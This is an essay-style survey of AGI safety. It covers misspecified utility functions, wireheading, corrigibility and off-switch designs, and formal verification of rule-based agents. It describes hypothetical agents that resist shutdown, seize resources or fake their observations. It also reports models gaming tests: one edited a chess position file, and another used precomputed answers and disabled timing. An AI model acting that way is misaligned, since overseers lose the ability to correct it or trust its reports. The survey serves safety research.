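Suppose somebody solved all of these problems, and the tank's controller became an AGI that could prove every successor would share its goal. If that goal was to keep the pressure reading below 100, a later successor might disconnect the sensor, and its predecessors would still have been right to trust it to pursue their goal.

Demski and colleagues also apply their definition of trust to people, so someone trusts an AI if they would not want to change it given the chance. By that standard, the AGI's designers learn very little from its trust in its successors, because they would want to change the goal as soon as they saw the loose wire.

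## The dangers of an explicit utility function, 2008 to 2026

The mistake in the tank controller's goal is easy to spot because the goal includes the pressure reading but not the pressure itself. When everyone can read a goal, people have a chance to catch such mistakes before the system runs. But an explicit utility function also gives a capable agent one exact quantity to maximize, and the agent places no weight on anything the function leaves out.

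### A chess robot that nobody can unplug

In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that even a robot built only to play chess could be dangerous. A powerful enough version would stop people from turning it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, though nobody had programmed it to.

He starts with self-modification. A better algorithm would help the robot win games for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to improve its own code. But a rewrite that subtly changed its goal would make it lose games for just as long. The robot therefore has a reason to work out exactly what its goal is, record it clearly and protect that record, even if its builders had left the goal implicit in a complicated procedure. It also has a reason to protect itself, since it can't play chess while it is off, and to acquire space, time, energy and matter,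 which help with almost any goal.

Omohundro allowed a few exceptions. For example, a system short of storage might delete parts of its utility function that it never expected to use, and one facing an enemy might add a preference for revenge and advertise it as a deterrent.

He thought the argument applied equally to neural networks, rule-based systems and theorem provers. If so, a logic-based AGI would start with an explicit goal of the kind that other systems would eventually write for themselves. He was predicting the behavior of systems far more advanced than any that existed in 2008.

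### The value that nobody wrote down

Suppose people care about four things and have 100 units of some resource to divide among them. The value of each thing is the square root of its share, so the first units matter most, and true utility is the sum of the four square roots. An even split gives 4 × √25 = 20. Now suppose the designers forget the fourth thing, and the agent maximises the sum of the other three. It gradually moves the fourth share to them:

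| Units left for the forgotten thing | Units for each of the others | Stated score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| 16 | 28 | 15.9 | 19.9 |
| 4 | 32 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 33 | 17.2 | 18.2 |
| 0 | 33.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 |

The first nine units raise the stated score by 0.9 and harm people by only 0.1. The last unit raises the score by less than 0.1 and harms them by 0.9. An agent would therefore do little harm if it stopped early, but if it continued to the last unit, it would do much of its damage for a tiny gain.

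An incomplete goal can still be better than none. If all 100 units had started with the fourth thing, true utility would have been 10, and the same agent would have raised it to 17.3. The loss in the table is limited because doing without the fourth thing is only somewhat bad. If we replace the square roots with logarithms, the fourth thing becomes more like a necessity, such as food. The utility it provides falls without limit as its share approaches zero, and nothing the agent does with the other three can make up for losing it.

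Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general theorem about such losses. They assume that people always prefer more of each thing they value, that the stated goal covers only some of those things, and that the agent pursues it as far as possible. The theorem has two further conditions:

- If the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than any given level of utility. In mathematical terms, the possible states with at least that much utility form a compact set.
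- At least one forgotten thing can fall low enough.

Then, for any level of utility, however low, the agent eventually brings people's utility down to that level or below. This holds whichever things the designers left out and whichever algorithm the agent uses. The second condition explains why utility stops falling at 17.3 in the square-root example but has no floor in the logarithmic one.

A readable goal only partly protects against this. Someone who reads it will find three clear, correct terms but will have to think of the missing fourth without help from the text.

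A goal can also fail because it includes something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that rewarding a means as if it were an end, even slightly, can lead to severe misalignment. Suppose an agent running a greenhouse earns 1,000 points for a harvest that takes 100 days, an average of 10 points a day. Because a harvest requires water, the designers add 50 points for each day the water tank is full. The agent can now earn 50 points a day by keeping the tank full and never watering the crops.

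Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that short goals work much better if people keep revising them and the agent leaves everything unmentioned as it is. Suppose the four shares are 49, 25, 25 and 1, so true utility is 7 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 18. People tell the agent to consider only the largest and smallest shares and freeze the other two. It evens out the 49 and the 1 to 25 each, and true utility reaches its maximum of 20, although the agent never had a complete goal. But nobody knows how to make an agent leave a long, unknown list of things alone. The agent also has to let people change its goal, which Omohundro's chess robot would have a reason to prevent.

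### A goal whose terms disappear

The greenhouse program's goal is soil_wet. Suppose it learns more about soil and replaces that one statement with the moisture at twenty depths. Its predictions improve, but its new model contains nothing called soil_wet, so the utility function no longer determines which outcomes are good.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. His example was an agent schooled in classical physics that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not mention atoms at all.

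He suggested translating each new state into a probability distribution over the old ones, then scoring it with the old utility function:

U(new state) = Σ P(old state | new state) × U(old state)

A program would choose the translation that let each model simulate the other as accurately as possible and predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four positions until it discovers a fifth. The best translation from ten runs matched the new ends with the old ends, split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones, and gave the new right-hand end a utility of 1, which is what most people would want.

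De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. It also matches states by how they behave and deliberately ignores their names. If the greenhouse's old sensor was near the surface, the best match for soil_wet might be surface moisture, and the program would keep the surface damp while the roots dried out. The model never included the designers' reason for caring about soil_wet, which was the plants.

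This danger is greater for a logic-based AGI that learns its own concepts than for one whose knowledge people write by hand. If the new concepts make sense to people, a programmer can translate the goal after each revision. But an AGI that often revised its ontology in terms it had coined itself would have to translate the goal without human help.

### An agent that controls its own score

One way to avoid an ontological crisis is to define utility by the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal or a moisture reading, because the possible inputs stay the same when the agent's theory of soil changes. De Blanc rejected this because people care about the world rather than the agent's inputs, and the agent might manipulate the signal.

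Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied that possibility with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them. They considered four idealised agents, too powerful for any computer to run:

| What the agent maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|
| Reward | Yes, to set its reward to the maximum |
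| Achieving a goal defined by its observations | Yes, to produce the observations that count as success |
| Correct predictions of its observations | Yes, to make its observations easy to predict |
| Knowledge of its environment | No, because observations it invents teach it nothing |

The reward agent doesn't need to be sure that the box exists. Suppose the maximum reward is 1, the agent thinks the box exists with probability P, and it expects a reward of 0.5 if the box exists and it ignores it. Using the box earns at least P on average, while ignoring it earns at most 0.5P + (1 − P), so using the box is better once P is above two-thirds. Ring and Orseau presented most of their results as arguments rather than strict theorems, and noted that a Gödel machine would not prevent the problem, because it could correctly prove that using the box raises its utility.

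EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic had raised its own score in a similar way decades earlier.

Omohundro's example was a chess robot that could increase its internal count of wins without playing. He thought the problem would disappear if designers defined utility by what happens in the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* similarly recommends calculating utility from the agent's model of its environment instead of from its raw observations. The paper acknowledges that the model has to be accurate, but says an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

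Another difficulty is that a utility function that refers to the world has to use the terms of the agent's model, and those terms can disappear when the model changes. Defining utility by the agent's observations avoids this problem, but the agent can then raise its utility by faking them. Nobody has found a general definition that avoids both problems.

### Indifference to the off switch

If people cannot be sure of writing the right goal, they will want to be able to stop the agent. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The AI would have a reason to seize the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted to remove this reason by making the AI indifferent to whether it was destroyed.

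Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked through the idea for an agent with a shutdown button. Suppose that normal operation is worth 100 to the agent and that people have a 50% chance of pressing the button. For a cost of 1 point in normal operation, the agent can trick them into a 10% chance or provoke them into a 90% chance. What it does depends on how highly its utility function rates shutting down:

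| Utility of shutting down | Do nothing | Trick people into not pressing | Provoke people into pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 89.1 | 9.9 |
| 200 | 150 | 109.1 | 189.9 |
| Whatever the agent would have expected without the press | 100 | 99 | 99 |

With utility indifference, the agent gets the amount in the last row. The utility function adds a correction to the value of shutting down, so that shutting down and continuing are worth the same whatever the agent does first. If the value of shutting down were fixed at 100, the agent would have a reason to prevent the button from being pressed if its prospects improved.

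This agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. But Soares and colleagues found two serious flaws. First, the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If it writes software for a fleet of construction machines, it won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when it shuts down.

The other, stranger flaw is that the agent can gain by arranging its own shutdown after bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5 points. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. When the button is pressed, the correction gives the agent the score it would expect with the button unpressed. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means heads, so the agent expects 10 points however the coin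 lands. An agent that couldn't reach its button might do something destructive after bad luck so that people would press it.

A different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second flaw, but the first comes from the balancing itself. Soares and colleagues also doubted that a list of penalties for deception would work, since the agent would still have a reason to look for deceptions the list didn't define. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the earlier results on shutdown resistance to a broad class of simple reward maximisers. These agents have one action that shuts them down with no further reward and another that permanently replaces their rewards with a large constant.

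### Uncertainty about the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues gave the agent a reason to accept shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their robot tries to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know exactly what that utility is, so it treats the person's decision to switch it off as evidence. Stuart Russell, one of the group, has since made this kind of uncertainty central to his approach to AI safety.

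Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking, it expects 7 − 3 = 4. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it proposes the plan to someone who always judges correctly, she allows the plan only when it is good, so the robot expects 7. It therefore prefers to leave the switch working.

If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, asking is worth 7 − 10e, which is better than 4 only if e is below 0.3. In this example, the robot defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot's own best guess. If it becomes 95% sure that its plan is good, it defers only if she is right more than 95% of the time. Refusing to defer can be sensible, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off, but it is less reassuring if the robot's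 confidence is misplaced.

Designers can't just make the robot extremely unsure of the person's values, because then it can't choose useful plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse as the robot has more actions to choose among. In their game, the robot can learn about the person's values only from her decision. A robot that could learn about them elsewhere might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) still finds that the robot needs some uncertainty to leave the switch alone when people have limited rationality.

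The robot also has to be uncertain about the right things. Soares and colleagues described an agent that is supposed to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure whether opiates or stimulants produce more of it. It would study the question carefully but resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of this kind of mistake. A robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person values. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot scores the bad outcome as +54. It then takes the risky plan and ignores an instruction to shut down. The error causes a loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, or 2.5 on average, while the person can never gain more than 2. More evidence about the person's values doesn't help,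 because the robot interprets it using the wrong formula.

In Carey's example, forcing the robot to obey the shutdown command restores a positive expected result of 0.9, unless it finds a way to avoid the situations in which the command works. He wanted shutdown to depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module, rather than on everything the robot believes about human values. Formal verification suits such a module well, but a proof about the module wouldn't rule out the robot avoiding it.

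MIRI made the related objection that an AI that is unsure about its goal has no further reason to defer to people once it has learned everything it thinks they can teach it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour.

Uncertainty also makes the goal harder to read. An auditor has to check a probability distribution over many utility functions instead of a single function, as well as the rules that link human behaviour to human values. Carey's sign error would be one character somewhere in that distribution or those rules.

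### Whether the system has to maximise anything

These dangers are greatest for an agent that maximises a fixed utility function as far as it can, but a designer can write down a goal without building such an agent. The original greenhouse program stops looking for actions once it has a way to make the soil wet. MYCIN recommended antibiotics and had no goal that would lead it to prevent anyone from switching it off. In the square-root example, an agent that accepted a stated score of 15.9 would leave people only 0.1 worse off. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several studies of this approach, which limits how hard a system optimises so that mistakes in its objective do less damage.

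A written goal also has advantages while people still control the system. If someone notices the missing fourth value, the designers can add a term, recalculate what the agent would do and publish the change for others to check. A proof that the agent chooses correctly according to its utility function can remain valid after the edit.

Omohundro thought that powerful systems would become maximisers anyway. According to the coherence arguments he relied on, an agent that does not act as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function can lose resources for nothing. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving in circles, wasting fuel. A self-improving AI would have a reason to remove such flaws from itself.

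Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this proves much less than it seems to. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that ranks that exact history above every other. A robot that twitches at random is therefore coherent, but it has no use for money or power. The driver's circles are a waste only if the driver cares about fuel. So coherence alone does not imply that a system will pursue goals in the world, let alone protect itself.

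Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagreed with Shah's conclusion, arguing that coherence arguments create pressure towards goal-directed behaviour even if they don't logically require it. This is plausible for an agent that has many conflicting aims and can edit itself, because resolving the conflicts would make it pursue its remaining aims more consistently. It is less plausible for a theorem prover that only answers questions. Shah accepted that people will probably build goal-directed systems because they are useful, but people could choose not to.

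Designers can also drop the theorem's assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes agents that have preferences between futures of the same length but none between a shorter future and a longer one, so they choose at random when the lengths differ. No utility function can represent such preferences. The design is meant to produce an agent that works well for as long as it runs without trying to run for longer.

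### Networks without a written goal

An AI can game its objective even when the goal is not written into its code. In early 2025, researchers at Palisade Research told language models to win against a strong chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes won by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces, which was similar to the trick Omohundro had imagined for his chess robot. In June 2025, the testing organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3, asked to make a program faster, had found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated. It had also disabled part of the timing mechanism.

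Neither model contained a utility function that anyone could read. People had written instructions and scoring rules, and training had shaped the networks in ways their developers could only partly examine. The theorem about forgotten values also applies to a training score if a system pursues it far enough, but reading the score doesn't establish what the trained network will pursue. METR's researchers could see from the record of o3's actions that it had cheated, but they had no line of code to correct.

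## Rule-based agents whose decisions were formally checked, 2006 to 2026

When an agent built from written rules makes a bad decision, its programmers can find the rule responsible and change it. If the agent is small enough, a computer can also check in advance every decision the agent might make. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis, Matt Webster and colleagues, most of them at the University of Liverpool, ran this check on agents that controlled satellites in a laboratory and an aircraft in a flight simulator. Their work is the strongest practical evidence that people can verify an AI with explicit beliefs and goals.

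### Beliefs, goals and plans

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, describe agents that store beliefs, which may be false, and goals. A programmer also writes a set of plans. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. A greenhouse agent might have this one:

- **Trigger:** the agent acquires the goal soil_wet.
- **Condition:** it believes tank_full and does not believe valve_open.
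- **Steps:** open the valve, then add the belief valve_open.

The agent makes the high-level decisions and leaves the details to ordinary control software, much as a pilot leaves steady flight to the autopilot. Another layer turns measurements into beliefs. When fuel pressure drops, for example, it records the belief that a thruster is broken. "Belief" here means only a stored statement, and nobody in the group suggested that the agents had beliefs in the human sense.

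The group verified the agent with a model checker, a program that explores everything a system can do and tests each state against a required property. Their checker, AJPF, runs the agent's own code. Whenever the agent reads its sensors, AJPF splits the run into one branch for each possible reading. Two yes-or-no inputs give four branches each time, and over a million sequences after ten rounds. Many of these sequences lead to the same state, which AJPF needs to explore only once. If a branch violates the property, AJPF reports the events that led to the violation.

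*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for an earthquake survivor. Using AJPF, Dennis and colleagues verified that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares. They then proved that the robot finds the survivor, assuming that its sensors and motors work and that the survivor stays still. The proof fails if the survivor can move, because the two could keep missing each other.

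### Choices instead of outcomes

The group proved that the agent never chooses an action it believes will lead to something bad, whereas a conventional safety theorem would be that nothing bad ever happens. Checking this requires no model of the outside world, because the beliefs and the choice are both inside the program. The result is close to what Yudkowsky and Russell had separately hoped for, a guarantee about what an AI tries to do given what it knows. MIRI published an interview with Fisher about the work, *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*.

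Fisher and colleagues defend the narrower theorem by comparing the agent to a pilot. When regulators certify an ordinary aircraft, they usually assume that a well-informed pilot will try to keep it safe. Engineers can check whether a symbolic agent will do the same. If a verified agent then causes an accident, investigators can rule out a deliberate choice and look for a false or missing belief.

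But an agent can also satisfy the theorem by being unaware of danger. If an aircraft's agent never consulted its collision sensor, it would never believe another aircraft was near, so it would never knowingly fly into one. Engineers therefore also have to prove that the agent keeps checking the sensor.

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues formally checked the agent in charge of a simulated uncrewed aircraft. They wrote 23 properties based on Britain's Rules of the Air and on interviews with experts about what competent pilots do. For example, the agent must keep consulting its collision sensor during flight, and it must never believe it is taxiing unless it believes it has clearance. The checker found that one property was false for a version of the agent, so the team traced the mistake,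 corrected it and ran the check again.

Some of the formulas cover less than the rules they represent. Three rules require pilots to turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on, to take all possible measures against a collision, and not to fly dangerously close to other aircraft. Webster and colleagues translated all three into the same formula: if the agent believes there is an intruder, it will eventually believe it has switched to emergency avoidance. The formula doesn't include turning right. The team considered it adequate because switching was all the agent could do, and they assumed the route planner would then steer the aircraft correctly. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so an agent that switched too late could still pass.

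To check a rule about staying 500 feet away from other aircraft, the team added positions and speeds to the model. One intruder approached head-on at a constant altitude, and the team varied the collision sensor's range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps. The checker confirmed that the aircraft kept its distance in all of the roughly one thousand cases. This verifies an outcome, but only in one simulated encounter.

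### Faults that testing had missed

The satellite agents were a harder test because their programmers had not written them with verification in mind. The programmers had already tested the code on physical models in a laboratory and in simulation, where a "gremlin" program caused hardware failures. Dennis and colleagues then used AJPF and found cases that the plans did not handle. For example, the agent might learn that another thruster had broken only after abandoning a manoeuvre, or a thruster it had repaired might break again. Fisher and colleagues describe another case, in which a satellite that received new orders while recovering from a fuel leak could try to go to two places at once.

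The programmers could read every plan, but the mistakes appeared only when events happened in an unusual order. The model checker found these mistakes, which reading and testing had missed.

The checks took from seconds to over an hour on a laptop:

| What the agent controlled | Property checked | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite, with no failures | If planning and movement work, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
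| One satellite, with one thruster that can break | The same, if repairs also work | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, with three thrusters that can break | If planning works, it eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| A formation of four satellites | It never believes it has given one satellite two positions | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
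| The same four, changing formation | If all four respond, it eventually believes they have moved from a square into a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The properties in the table differ, so it is only a rough guide to how the work grows. Dennis and colleagues also wanted to check the second property with all three thrusters able to break, but the calculation was too large to set up in a reasonable time.

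### How the states multiply

Like the rows of ONCOCIN's tables, an agent's possible states double with every independent yes-or-no belief, so 20 beliefs give about a million states and 40 give about a trillion. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion. The three-thruster check covered about 3.5 states a second, so a million states would take three and a half days and a trillion would take about 10,000 years. A computer a million times faster could check the trillion in three and a half days, but 20 more beliefs would bring the time back to 10,000 years. Many combinations never occur in a real agent, which leaves fewer states to check, but the table shows how quickly the number can still rise.

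The group reduced it in several ways:

- **Thresholds.** The agent reasons about whether a thruster is broken, not about the exact fuel pressure, so two possibilities replace thousands.
- **Timing.** The checker lets the inputs change only when the agent acts, as if thinking took no time. It therefore doesn't cover news that arrives while the agent is deciding.
- **Fewer inputs.** The one-thruster check left out failures of the other two, so its result does not apply if one of them breaks.
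- **Separate checks.** Four agents with 1,000 states each could have a trillion joint states, but checking them one at a time covers only 4,000. The team then has to combine the results, using assumptions such as that every message arrives.

A check on an agent's decisions can also be combined with a separate proof about physics. Other researchers had proved that cars following certain rules about distance and braking would not collide. Dennis and colleagues wrote a cruise-control agent that also tried to reach the speed limit, and checked that it accelerated only when it believed the distance was safe. If the car correctly calculates whether the distance is safe, trying to reach the speed limit does not make the agent break the acceleration rule that the collision proof relies on.

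### Choosing the least bad option

Sometimes every available action breaks a rule. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, designed an agent for such cases and verified that it chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs. People give the agent a ranked list of principles. A separate planner proposes actions and labels each with the principles it would break.

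*Specifying Agent Ethics* (2024) reports a check of how an aircraft would choose an emergency landing site. Up to three sites might be available: an empty field, a field with power lines and a public road. A model checker tried all seven possible combinations of available sites and confirmed that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

The check shows only that the agent follows the ranking, which may itself be wrong. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* points out that even a perfect ethical reasoner could cause unethical behaviour if the robot mistranslated what it perceived.

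### Robots that act only on a proof

In these projects, engineers checked the agent's decisions before it ran. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) had instead proposed that robots reason about ethics as they work. A robot would take only actions that could be proved permissible under an ethical code chosen by people. The code would be written in deontic logic, which adds terms such as "ought" to ordinary logic. Bringsjord and colleagues wanted people to be able to follow the proofs, so they chose a style close to the way mathematicians argue. They rejected resolution, a method that many theorem provers use, because few people can read its proofs.

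Their example has two hospital robots. One could switch off a patient's life support to provide organs for five other people, and the other could delay a second patient's expensive pain medicine. Of four candidate codes, only the one that forbids both actions allows a proof that neither will happen. The proof assumes that the robots obey their code, so it helps people choose a code but doesn't verify the robots' software.

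The method runs into trouble when somebody has already broken a rule. Bringsjord and colleagues discuss a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963:

1. Jones ought to perform a life-saving operation.
2. It ought to be that, if he performs it, he tells the patient he will.
3. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient he will.
4. He doesn't perform it.

This could easily happen, but in standard deontic logic the first two statements imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and the last two imply that he ought not to. The logic also rules out both being true, so the four statements together are contradictory. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a robot that needed to prove an action was permitted could do so for any action, including switching off the life support. Bringsjord and colleagues knew of other logics that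 avoid the paradox and were working to adapt them.

The proof search may also fail to reach a verdict, in which case the robot was to stop and consult people. This is sensible if waiting is harmless, but the code in the hospital example forbids delaying the pain medicine, so a robot that waits may break it. The logic for that example is decidable, but Bringsjord and colleagues noted that even Isaac Asimov's rule against harming people needs a more expressive one. A search in that logic, as in first-order logic, might never end, so the designers would need a time limit and a safe default action. Bringsjord and colleagues expected a robot in one setting, such as a hospital, to need at most about four million statements, and thought that theorem provers could already handle that many fast enough.

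### From small agents to a general one

An agent checked beforehand does not have to wait for a proof while it runs, as long as its plans stay the same. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) observed that model checkers could not keep up with a changing system in real time. Fisher and colleagues acknowledged that they had not dealt with planning and learning in any detail. They suggested that an agent might check its own new plans, but it would then have to wait for a proof again.

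The recommended design has changed little. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) advised engineers to have a symbolic component make an autonomous system's main decisions, so that those decisions could be verified. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) follows this advice. It again proposes an agent with beliefs, goals and plans, and gives AJPF as an example of a suitable checker. It adds that engineers could translate the verified properties into everyday language, so that people without training in logic can judge whether the properties match the requirements. This would help with formulas like the one that replaced three Rules of the Air.

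Nobody could check every combination of statements in a knowledge base the size of Cyc. A more plausible design for a general agent would use a language model to propose plans and a small verified program to choose among them. The ethical aircraft agent already worked this way, with an ordinary planner in place of the language model. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the agent's designers expected unusual situations to require planning or learning methods that are hard to verify, so they verified only the choice among the resulting plans.

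The proof about the choice would still hold, as it did when a trained network supplied the greenhouse program's predictions. But the language model, or another unverified component, would also have to label each plan with the harm it might do. A few labels cover most of what matters in an emergency landing, but a general agent might write software, run a laboratory or negotiate a contract, and nobody has a list of labels that covers all the harm it could do in such work.

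## The argument over whether any general system could stay readable, 2022 to 2026

Fisher and his colleagues could read their agents' plans partly because other software handled perception and flight. A general AI would have to handle such tasks itself, and since 2022 people concerned with AI safety have argued about whether any system that could do so would stay readable. Some think neural networks are unusually opaque, while others think any system that knew as much would be about as hard to read, however it was built. Most of the debate took place on the forum LessWrong, so it relies more on reasoning than on experiments.

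### Removing the names

John Wentworth, in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, started from a small causal diagram of the kind found in Judea Pearl's work. The season affects whether a sprinkler runs and whether it rains, either of these can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. Like the greenhouse program, a program that calculates with this diagram makes no use of the names. Here are the diagram's five arrows with the original names, with random strings, and with names from another subject that Wentworth suggested:

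| Original names | Random strings | Another subject |
|---|---|---|
| season → sprinkler | vq8 → t31 | season → room temperature |
| season → rain | vq8 → m07 | season → exercise |
| sprinkler → wet pavement | t31 → zk4 | room temperature → sleep quality |
| rain → wet pavement | m07 → zk4 | exercise → sleep quality |
| wet pavement → slippery pavement | zk4 → b95 | sleep quality → next day's productivity |

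A reader who saw only the middle column could not tell whether the program was about pavements or sleep. Wentworth thought that interpretability was about connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world, and that logical and causal models did no more than neural networks to solve this problem. We can no more check that a node named "tree" reliably represents trees than we can check that an unnamed neuron does. He added that we might be lucky that neural networks were winning, because nobody assumes they know what an unlabelled neuron means.

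The AI researcher Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who built XCON) gave this warning long before the debate, in his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. A blog post with the same title (Paine, 2009) explains that he was ridiculing programmers who named parts of a program after what they hoped those parts would do. Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* quotes his test. A program might record that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, the statement "looks much more dubious". McDermott also advised anyone who called a program's main loop UNDERSTAND to rename it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something, as quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023).

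Wentworth's test removes what the symbols refer to, but the middle column still contains useful information about how they are related. A reader can work out that forcing t31 to change may affect zk4 and b95 but not m07, and that observing m07 may provide evidence about t31, because both depend on vq8. This would usually be much harder to extract from a network trained on the same data.

Byrnes was writing about this structure when he replied that a model with five unlabelled parts is easier to read than one with 5,000. He thought Wentworth's point was true and important but his title was too strong, and suggested "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too" instead.

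Yudkowsky extended the test by asking whether the meanings would come back after someone deleted the names. In a hand-written knowledge base, he wrote, "they don't grow back". Meanings may be easier to recover in a neural network. If part of it responds to pictures of trees, it will keep doing so whatever anyone calls it, and a researcher can rediscover the connection by showing it more pictures. MYCIN was connected to patients only through the doctor who typed the answers, so someone who found its rules with every name scrambled would have struggled to work out which symbol meant steroids.

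### Where to store the colour of tires

In August 2025 Byrnes discussed a 2022 tweet in which Yudkowsky complained about AI made of inscrutable matrices. Byrnes couldn't work out what the readable alternative was supposed to be. He asked whether a fact such as "tires are usually black" would be in the human-written source code.

If an AGI's source code states that tires are usually black, it must also state a huge number of similar facts, with their exceptions. There are many types of tire, some aren't black, and black ones stop looking black when they get muddy. Byrnes thought the code would become so long that nobody could make sense of it, and cited Cyc as an example. If the fact isn't in the source code, the code must define an algorithm that learns it. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and Yudkowsky considered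 GPT-3 inscrutable.

Changing the form of what the system learns doesn't obviously make it easier to read. Byrnes imagined replacing GPT-3's 175 billion parameters with as many arrows in a causal diagram, one of which might record that node 484280985 connects to node 687664334 with a weight of 0.034. Having far fewer parameters would help, but he doubted that the knowledge would fit. An average adult knows about 20,000 words, so a model with 175,000 parameters would have fewer than nine for each word, and those would also have to cover everything else it knew.

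One commenter proposed a middle way, in which the learner would store each concept in a standard format that people understood, with a known role in the system's thinking, even if there were a billion concepts. People couldn't read them all, but they could look up any one and know what kind of thing it was. This seems the best answer to Byrnes's question, but nobody in the discussion had a learner that did this and matched a language model.

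Other commenters thought that most of the knowledge could stay unreadable as long as people could read the goals and the procedure for choosing actions, which is roughly what the Friendly AI plan assumed. This requires the knowledge to be separate from the goals and the procedure. One commenter pointed out that a language model doesn't separate them, because training produces its knowledge and whatever it uses to make decisions together, in the same network. A logic-based AGI could be designed to keep them separate, but people would still have to understand the learned concepts that its goals used.

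### Legg's theorem

Some participants thought mathematics had already settled whether a general system could stay readable. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be roughly that complex.

His predictors read a string of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it never guesses wrong. The complexity of a sequence, written K, is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

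For every predictor there is a sequence it always gets wrong. To construct it, run the predictor and write down the opposite of each guess:

| Predictor | Sequence it always gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, … |
| Repeat the last digit (guess 0 at the start) | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … |
| Repeat the digit before the last (guess 0 for the first two) | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, … |

The second predictor learns the sequence that defeats the first, and the third learns the one that defeats the second, but each has a sequence of its own that it can't learn. The theorem follows in four steps:

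1. Take any predictor p and construct the sequence that contradicts all its guesses. It never learns this sequence.
2. A program can generate the sequence by running p and flipping each answer. This takes only a few extra lines, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c, where c is a small constant.
3. If p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less, this one must have complexity greater than n.
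4. So K(p) + c > n, which means that p's own complexity is at least about n.

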